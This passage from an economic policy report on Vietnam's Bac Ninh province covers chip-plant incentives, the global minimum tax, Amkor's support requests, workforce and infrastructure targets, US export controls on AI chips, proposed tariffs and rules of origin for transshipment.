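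- Chip plants may import used production lines that meet the science ministry's criteria. This could help Amkor as it moves module production from South Korea.
- Highly qualified staff on chip projects pay no income tax on their salaries for five years.
- Companies that make materials or parts directly for chip plants qualify for the same support as the plants, which could help Vietnamese suppliers.
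- Local budgets must pay part of the cost of chip plants' buildings, infrastructure and equipment, at rates that each People's Council sets.

Some incentives also reward research and local purchasing. To qualify for the highest support, a high-tech enterprise must either develop advanced technology itself or meet a minimum share of local content and spend at least 1% of its revenue, after deducting inputs, on research in Vietnam. "Strategic technology enterprises" also get the highest support, but they normally have to be at least 51% Vietnamese-owned, which excludes Amkor and Samsung unless the prime minister makes an exception.

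Vietnam's investment law forbids the state from imposing local-content quotas or making investors favour domestic goods, so Bac Ninh cannot order foreign manufacturers to buy from local firms. Officials can reward local purchasing. They can also ask for it, as the prime minister did with Samsung in August.

### The global minimum tax

As part of an international agreement, Vietnam has since 2024 applied a 15% minimum tax to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, including Samsung and Amkor. If a group's effective tax rate in Vietnam is below 15%, Vietnam collects the difference as a top-up tax.

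Suppose a group's only business in Vietnam is a plant that makes $100 million of profit and pays tax at 5%. Its ordinary tax bill is $5 million. The 15% minimum is $15 million, so before any deductions the plant owes a top-up of $10 million and pays the same total as it would at a 15% rate.

The deductions can be large for a chip plant. For 2026 the international rules exempt profit equal to 7.4% of the value of tangible assets and 9.4% of payroll. If the plant has $500 million of buildings and machines and pays $20 million in wages, about $39 million of its profit is exempt. The top-up applies to the remaining $61 million and comes to $6.1 million. Tax breaks are still worth something, especially to companies with a lot of equipment, but much less than before.

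Cash support keeps more of its value under the minimum tax than a low tax rate does. The rules generally treat a grant as income, so a company that receives $10 million and pays 15% tax on it keeps $8.5 million. A grant also helps a plant that has not yet made a profit, whereas a low tax rate does not. Amkor's plant, for example, broke even only in the last quarter of 2025.

The government set up a national Investment Support Fund at the end of 2024, partly in response to the minimum tax. The fund can cover part of what large high-tech investors spend on training, research and equipment. Amkor might therefore get cash from either the national fund or Bac Ninh's own budget.

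### Amkor's requests

According to the website index.vn, Kim Sung Hun, the head of Amkor's Vietnamese subsidiary, asked Bac Ninh's party secretary on 6 April 2026 for support worth 3% of investment capital, measures to keep workers in the chip industry, and priority supplies of liquefied petroleum gas for chip plants if energy runs short.

Support worth three per cent of Amkor's $1.6 billion of registered capital would be $48 million. If it covered only the roughly $700 million that Amkor had probably spent by the end of 2025, it would be $21 million. Either sum is much more than the $5.75 million that Amkor had contributed to the state budget, by the same account. Recovering the money in tax could take many years, so the main reasons to pay it are jobs, skills and future investment.

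Local wages help explain the request for help with keeping workers. Amkor's Vietnamese employees earned an average of VND 12.2 million a month (about $460). Trần reports that graduates in trades such as welding and industrial electrics start on VND 10–12 million and that employers hire nearly all of them immediately. A trained Amkor technician may therefore have little financial reason to stay. Higher pay would be the obvious remedy, but Amkor's managers may hope for public money for housing or training instead.

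The secretary told the People's Committee and its departments to study the requests and arrange another meeting, but he promised no money. He said Bac Ninh would take anything beyond its powers to the central government. Under the 2025 law, the People's Council can set local support for chip plants, so at least part of the first request is within Bac Ninh's powers. Priority for LPG probably needs help from national ministries.

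### The chip plan to 2030

Bac Ninh has published several chip plans, and their targets do not cover the same territory. The old province issued one on 22 May 2025, shortly before the merger. Bac Ninh Portal's *Semiconductor industry development plan of Bac Ninh province to 2030* (2025) lists its targets for 2030:

- one or two chip design companies
- one chip manufacturing plant, presumably for wafer fabrication, since the plan counts packaging separately
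- five packaging and testing plants
- more than $1.5 billion a year in chip revenue, with 10–15% of the value added locally
- more than 5,000 engineers and other graduates in the industry.

The value-added target is revealingly modest. It implies only $150–225 million a year of local value from $1.5 billion in sales.

After the merger, Bac Ninh set a target of training at least 30,050 chip workers by 2030. About 540 of them, or 1.8%, would be university graduates, according to Việt Nam News' *Bắc Ninh aims to become Việt Nam's leading semiconductor industrial hub*. Another 43.3% would be college-level technicians, and the remaining 16,500 or so would get intermediate training or improve their existing skills. This mix suits packaging plants, which need many technicians and machine operators, but it would include too few graduates to staff a large design industry.

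Bac Ninh's main policy for reaching the target is Resolution 113, which its People's Council passed on 10 December 2025. The resolution supports vocational training for chips, AI and digital technology until 2030. Kim and Vu report that this support includes tuition fees, retraining costs and study abroad. Eleven months later, the education department was drafting changes to the resolution, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Bắc Ninh lấy ý kiến dự thảo hỗ trợ đào tạo nghề* (2026). Neither Kim and Vu nor Bac Ninh Portal gives a budget for the plans.

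The Bac Giang College of Industrial Technology trained more than 200 students in 2024 at the request of companies such as Luxshare and Foxconn (Báo Bắc Ninh, 2025). That figure covers one college and predates the resolution, but Bac Ninh would need to train about 6,000 people a year from 2026 to 2030 to meet its target. In September 2026 local firms also gained a 20-member semiconductor association, meant to connect suppliers and organise training (Hà, 2026, *Bắc Ninh có Hội Bán dẫn*).

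### Skilled workers, power and water

Estimates of how many chip workers Bac Ninh will need vary widely. *Bac Ninh Targets Semiconductor Industry Revenue of 1.5 Billion USD/Year*, a page by the consultancy Premia TNC, gives 10,000–15,000 by 2030, while Báo Bắc Ninh (2025) gives about 40,000. The merger and different definitions of the industry may explain much of the gap. Báo Bắc Ninh also reports that firms struggle to find engineers and sometimes bring in foreign experts to run production lines and train local staff.

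The existing workforce is mostly unskilled. Before the merger, chip companies in Bac Giang employed 8,074 people, according to The Saigon Times. Of these, more than 6,300 were unskilled, 707 had degrees and 175 were foreign experts.

Chip plants also have to compete with other factories for workers. Bac Ninh's businesses employ more than 820,000 people, and Trần reports a forecast that they will need about 1.4 million by 2030, over a third of the current population. Even if the forecast is much too high, Bac Ninh will need many workers from other provinces, who will need housing.

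Electricity supply is a less constant problem than labour, but shortages can stop production altogether. In May and June 2023, heat and drought left northern Vietnam short of power, and rolling cuts reached industrial parks in Bac Ninh and Bac Giang. A new high-voltage line has carried more electricity north from central Vietnam since August 2024. This reduces the risk of shortages, but demand from factories is also growing.

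Premia TNC also reports that the old province had no specialised chip park and too little infrastructure for ultra-pure water. Packaging plants need purified water for sawing wafers and plating, and can treat it on site. Wafer fabrication needs far more, so the shortage would matter most if Bac Ninh attracted the manufacturing plant in its plan.

### Digital transformation

Vietnamese policy divides digital transformation into digital government, in which officials share electronic records and offer services online; the digital economy, which covers companies' use of data and software; and digital society, which covers residents' use of digital services in daily life. A national law on all three took effect on 1 July 2026, according to HCMIU's *As of July 1, 2026, Vietnam has established a new legal framework*.

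The law requires public digital systems to work together (Hạ, 2026, *Two tech laws take effect from July 1*). Factories would benefit by no longer having to give the same documents to several offices. Much of this depends on the central government. Since July 2025, for example, companies and residents have applied for public services through a single national website instead of separate provincial ones.

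Bac Ninh's own documents are mainly plans. The old province adopted one on innovation and digital transformation in February 2025, according to Bac Ninh Portal's *Building Bac Ninh into an important stronghold* (2025). In August, the merged province's Bắc Ninh People's Committee issued *Kế hoạch Thực hiện Nghị quyết số 71/NQ-CP* (2025), a plan to carry out national policy on science, innovation and digital transformation.

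The most concrete claim about service to factories is Kim and Vu's statement that a "60% green lane" for high-tech procedures has greatly shortened processing times. They give no times from before or after, and the 60% may be the intended reduction. A green lane can work without new software, by putting some applications first.

Evidence of digital change is firmer inside factories, through Samsung's smart-factory programme. Bac Ninh's training policy also covers AI. The Bac Giang college and the company Haizhichen Vietnam Artificial Intelligence have set up a training centre for chips, AI and new energy.

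For now, changes in the law probably affect factories more than digital government does. An investor who can replace several advance approvals with a written commitment saves time even if all the forms are on paper.

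## US export controls and tariffs

Two sets of US rules affect Bac Ninh's factories. Export controls restrict advanced technology entering Vietnam, partly because it might move on to China. Tariffs and customs rules apply to goods that leave Vietnam for the United States, where officials suspect that some of them are really Chinese. For example, smuggling an AI chip from Vietnam to China breaks export controls, while relabelling a Chinese lamp as Vietnamese to sell it in the United States evades tariffs.

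### Vietnam in Country Group D

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of commercial goods and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its list of countries of concern, Country Group D, has five columns: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). Vietnam is in D:1 and D:3, while China is in every column except D:2.

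Companies can still sell technology to a D:1 country, but they need licences for more products. The toughest chip rules apply to D:5 countries and Macau, so they do not cover Vietnam.

Vietnam has long wanted to be removed from the list. When its leader, Tô Lâm, met President Trump in Washington on 20 February 2026, Trump indicated that he would tell US agencies to consider removing Vietnam from both columns, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026). Vietnam was still asking in June, and in August the official list, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, still included it in both columns.

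Only a published rule changes the list, and that can take months even after a firm decision. The White House announced on 26 October 2025 that it had lifted the arms embargo on Cambodia, but the rule removing Cambodia from D:5 did not take effect until 3 February 2026 (BIS 2026). Vietnam has been promised only a review. BIS's summary of its large November rule on chips doesn't mention removing Vietnam, so the rest of this section treats it as still in D:1.

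### Which chips need a licence

Export control category 3A090.a covers the most powerful computing chips, including those used for AI. Whether a chip falls into this category depends mainly on its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches if it does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second (600 × 8 = 4,800). Smaller chips for data centres can also qualify if they have enough performance per square millimetre.

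US law covers many of these chips even if no American company makes them, because fabrication plants around the world use US software and machines. A shipment from Taiwan to Bac Ninh can therefore need a US licence.

BIS first required licences for such chips going to China in October 2022, and a year later extended the requirement to countries in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including Vietnam. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration replaced this with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, leaving exporters unsure which of the older requirements still applied.

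BIS clarified in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that a buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence wherever the buyer itself is. Luxshare and Goertek are Chinese companies, so their Bac Ninh factories would need licences for AI chips even if Vietnam left Country Group D.

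### Why BIS counts transistors

A packaging plant may not know how powerful its customers' chips are. BIS worried that a designer could exploit this by ordering modest-looking dies from a fabrication plant, then paying an OSAT to join several of them into one powerful AI processor.

In a rule that took effect in January 2025, BIS (2025) therefore reversed the burden of proof. The rule covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, made with "16/14 nanometre" or more advanced technology. When a fabricator or an OSAT ships such a chip, BIS presumes that it belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. The January rule gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption:

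- **The designer's status.** BIS has approved the designer by name, or the designer counts as "authorized" because it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and agrees to report on its orders.
- **The fabricator's word.** The fabricator packages the chip itself, outside D:5 countries and Macau, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
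- **An approved OSAT's word.** An OSAT on BIS's list packages the chip and attests to the same limit.

The transistor limit applies to the whole package, so a company cannot avoid it by joining small dies. To estimate the count, the company can multiply each die's area by the number of transistors that the fabrication process can fit in a square millimetre. At 200 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 100 square millimetres would count as 20 billion. This method can overstate the true number, so in close cases the company may use design software instead.

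For packages without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI processors need, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text contains no separate figure for 2028.

BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) lists 24 approved outsourced chip assembly and test companies, including Amkor Technology and Samsung Electronics, but not Hana Micron or FPT. The omission hardly affects Hana Micron's work in Bac Ninh, because the company packages memory chips there and the list matters for advanced logic chips. FPT could not certify an advanced logic chip for export-control purposes, though its new plant may never handle one.

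### The rule of November 2026

The BIS interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies while the public comments on it. Because an executive order changed the term, the rule uses "SI" (short for "super intelligence") where earlier rules used "AI". "SI semiconductors" are the same AI chips as before.

Much of the rule concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Three other changes matter more to Bac Ninh.

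BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is again clear that exporters need a licence to send a 3A090.a chip to Vietnam, unless an exception applies.

BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Vietnam was already covered through D:1, so its absence from this list doesn't show that BIS considers it a lower risk. Vietnam may be worse off than Malaysia in one respect, because the new requirement for the five countries exempts chips for US-headquartered companies if exporters report the shipments, and BIS describes no such exemption for D:1 countries.

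The third change narrows the ways to overcome the presumption. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a fabricator or approved OSAT can no longer vouch for a chip if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five added countries. Only the designer's own status counts in those cases. 이 attributes the change to concern about Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia, which could order AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese plants by keeping transistor counts just under the limit. The article doesn't mention Vietnam, but the change covers Vietnamese designers because Vietnam is in D:1.

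### An example at Amkor's plant

A hypothetical logic chip has 20 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A Taiwanese plant fabricates it with 5-nanometre technology and sends the dies to Amkor in Bac Ninh for packaging. This example assumes that Amkor's approval, which is in its US parent's name, covers the Vietnamese subsidiary, and that none of the designers has a parent company in another country.

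| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by BIS | Designer's status overcomes the presumption | No change |
| South Korean, not approved | Either "authorized" status or Amkor's count overcomes it | No change for now; Amkor's count remains available if "authorized" status lapses |
| Vietnamese, not approved | Amkor's count overcomes it | Nothing overcomes it, so the chip needs a licence |

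The approved designer doesn't depend on Amkor's count at all. BIS has vetted it and accepts its figures for the chip's performance.

The South Korean designer has two options. It is eligible for temporary "authorized" status because South Korea is in the allied groups A:1 and A:5. In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), BIS moved the cut-off for this status from April to 31 December 2026. After that, only designers that have applied for full approval keep it, and only for 180 days, until about the end of June 2027. Even after the status ends, Amkor can attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, because South Korea is not in D:1, D:4 or D:5 or among the five added countries.

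The Vietnamese designer was never eligible for "authorized" status, because Vietnam is in neither allied group. Until November, it could rely on Amkor's transistor count. The same 20-billion-transistor chip is now treated as a 3A090.a chip, so the fabricator needs a licence to send the dies to Bac Ninh, and Amkor needs one to hand over the finished chips inside Vietnam.

The 20-billion-transistor chip is below the basic limit with or without HBM. In 2027, Amkor could vouch for a South Korean designer's 32-billion-transistor chip only if it had no HBM.

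A Vietnamese company can still apply to become an approved designer, because BIS bars only companies from D:5 countries and Macau. BIS considers the applicant's record and the quality of its home country's export controls, so Vietnam's laws could affect the outcome.

### What the controls mean for Bac Ninh's plants

The November rule probably changes little about Amkor's current work, because Apple and Qualcomm, two of its main customers, are approved designers. The rule is even less relevant to Samsung's phone factory, since the presumption applies mainly when a fabricator ships chips to a designer or an OSAT, not when a company exports finished phones.

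The rules don't prohibit packaging AI processors in Bac Ninh either. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception lets companies send 3A090.a chips to private manufacturers outside D:5 countries and Macau for production, as long as the designer is approved or authorized and the manufacturer has no parent in those places. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept this exception in November. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is an approved designer, so in principle Amkor could package Nvidia's processors in Bac Ninh without an individual licence. A more immediate obstacle is that Amkor has decided to install the necessary equipment in South Korea and Taiwan.

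The rule does more harm to Bac Ninh's ambitions in chip design. It won't affect a local company that designs simple power or sensor chips with older technology. But a company that moves to advanced logic chips will need BIS's approval or a licence before it can use the large packaging plant in its own city, while a South Korean competitor could use the same plant without either.

### Diversion and Vietnam's own controls

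There appears to be no public case of anyone diverting controlled AI chips to China through Bac Ninh, though successful smuggling may never become public. Bac Ninh's known chip plants handle few, if any, of the processors that smugglers want most, so a data centre or server warehouse would be a more obvious source.

Vietnam issued its own decree on strategic trade controls in October 2025. It requires licences to export listed weapons-related and dual-use goods, and also covers goods that only pass through the country. The decree matters because the US can use its export controls to punish a company that diverts a chip, but Vietnamese customs officers need powers under Vietnamese law to stop the shipment at the port of Hai Phong or the land border with China.

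The decree also supports Vietnam's case for leaving D:1, though enforcement will matter more than the text. BIS warned in November that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Its possible responses include lowering a country's status in the export control system and restricting imports from it, so failing to control chips could eventually hurt Vietnam's other exports too.

### The proposed tariff

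In 2025 Trump announced a 46% tariff on Vietnamese goods and later cut it to 20%, but smartphones and most chips were exempt. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law he had used did not authorise tariffs. His administration has since relied on other laws, some of which require an investigation first.

One such investigation concerns Vietnam's protection of intellectual property. In November 2026 it led to a proposed additional tariff of up to 35% on Vietnamese goods, or 20% if the two countries reach a trade agreement. The tariff is not yet in force, and Samsung has objected to it.

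A tariff applies to a product's full import value, not just the part added in Vietnam. On the hypothetical $250 phone described earlier, a 35% tariff would be $87.50, more than the $50 that the assembly factory added. A 20% tariff would equal that $50. Samsung would have to raise its US prices, accept lower profits or supply the United States from factories elsewhere, such as its plant in India. The tariff would not affect phones shipped from Bac Ninh to Europe.

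For Bac Ninh, whether phones are exempt therefore matters more than whether the tariff is 20% or 35%. An exemption like the one in 2025 would protect most of Samsung's business there. Samsung's objection doesn't prove that phones would lose that protection, because it may concern the televisions and appliances the company also makes in Ho Chi Minh City.

Chips face separate tariffs. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the United States raised tariffs on semiconductors that meet the performance thresholds in a new export rule for AI chips. Amkor's phone modules are unlikely to reach those thresholds, but a broader tariff could include them. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants a broader tariff with exemptions for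 companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. Amkor might qualify for an exemption because of its Arizona campus. Many of its Bac Ninh modules probably go to phone factories in Asia anyway, so a tariff on imported chips would not apply to them unless it also covered chips inside finished products.

### Origin and transshipment

Transshipment means sending goods through a third country. It is legal and routine, but it becomes fraud when an exporter uses it to hide where the goods come from.

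US customs officers usually treat a product as coming from the last country where it was "substantially transformed", meaning that work there turned the materials into a new product with a different name, character or use. Putting a Vietnamese label on finished Chinese earphones doesn't meet this test. Building a phone from hundreds of parts normally does, even if most of the parts are Chinese. The factory owner's nationality doesn't matter, so earphones that the Chinese company Luxshare makes in Bac Ninh can count as Vietnamese.

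This helps explain why estimates of transshipment differ so much. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, claimed in 2025 that about a third of Vietnam's exports to the United States were relabelled Chinese goods. Vietnam denies that fraud explains its trade surplus. Estimates depend largely on whether they include Chinese parts in goods assembled in Vietnam. If all $124 of imported parts in the hypothetical phone came from China, half of the phone's value would be Chinese without any illegal transshipment.

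Trade statistics can also mislead. Vietnam's imports from China and its exports to the United States have risen together, which would happen if exporters were relabelling goods, but also if factories in Bac Ninh were buying more Chinese screens and selling more phones. Investigators can distinguish the two only by checking whether individual firms export the same products they import, and whether their factories have the machines and workers to make what they sell.

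Vietnam has tightened its origin checks. In spring 2025 the trade ministry replaced VCCI, the chamber of commerce, as the issuer of several kinds of certificate of origin.

The clearest public case in present-day Bac Ninh concerns solar panels. In August 2023 the US Commerce Department found that Vina Solar, a Chinese-owned manufacturer in what was then Bac Giang, had circumvented US duties on Chinese solar products. The company had a factory there, but the department found that the work done in Vietnam was too minor to exempt products with Chinese components from the duties. A phone or chip company with a real factory in Bac Ninh could face the same question if the United States applied stricter tests of origin to electronics.
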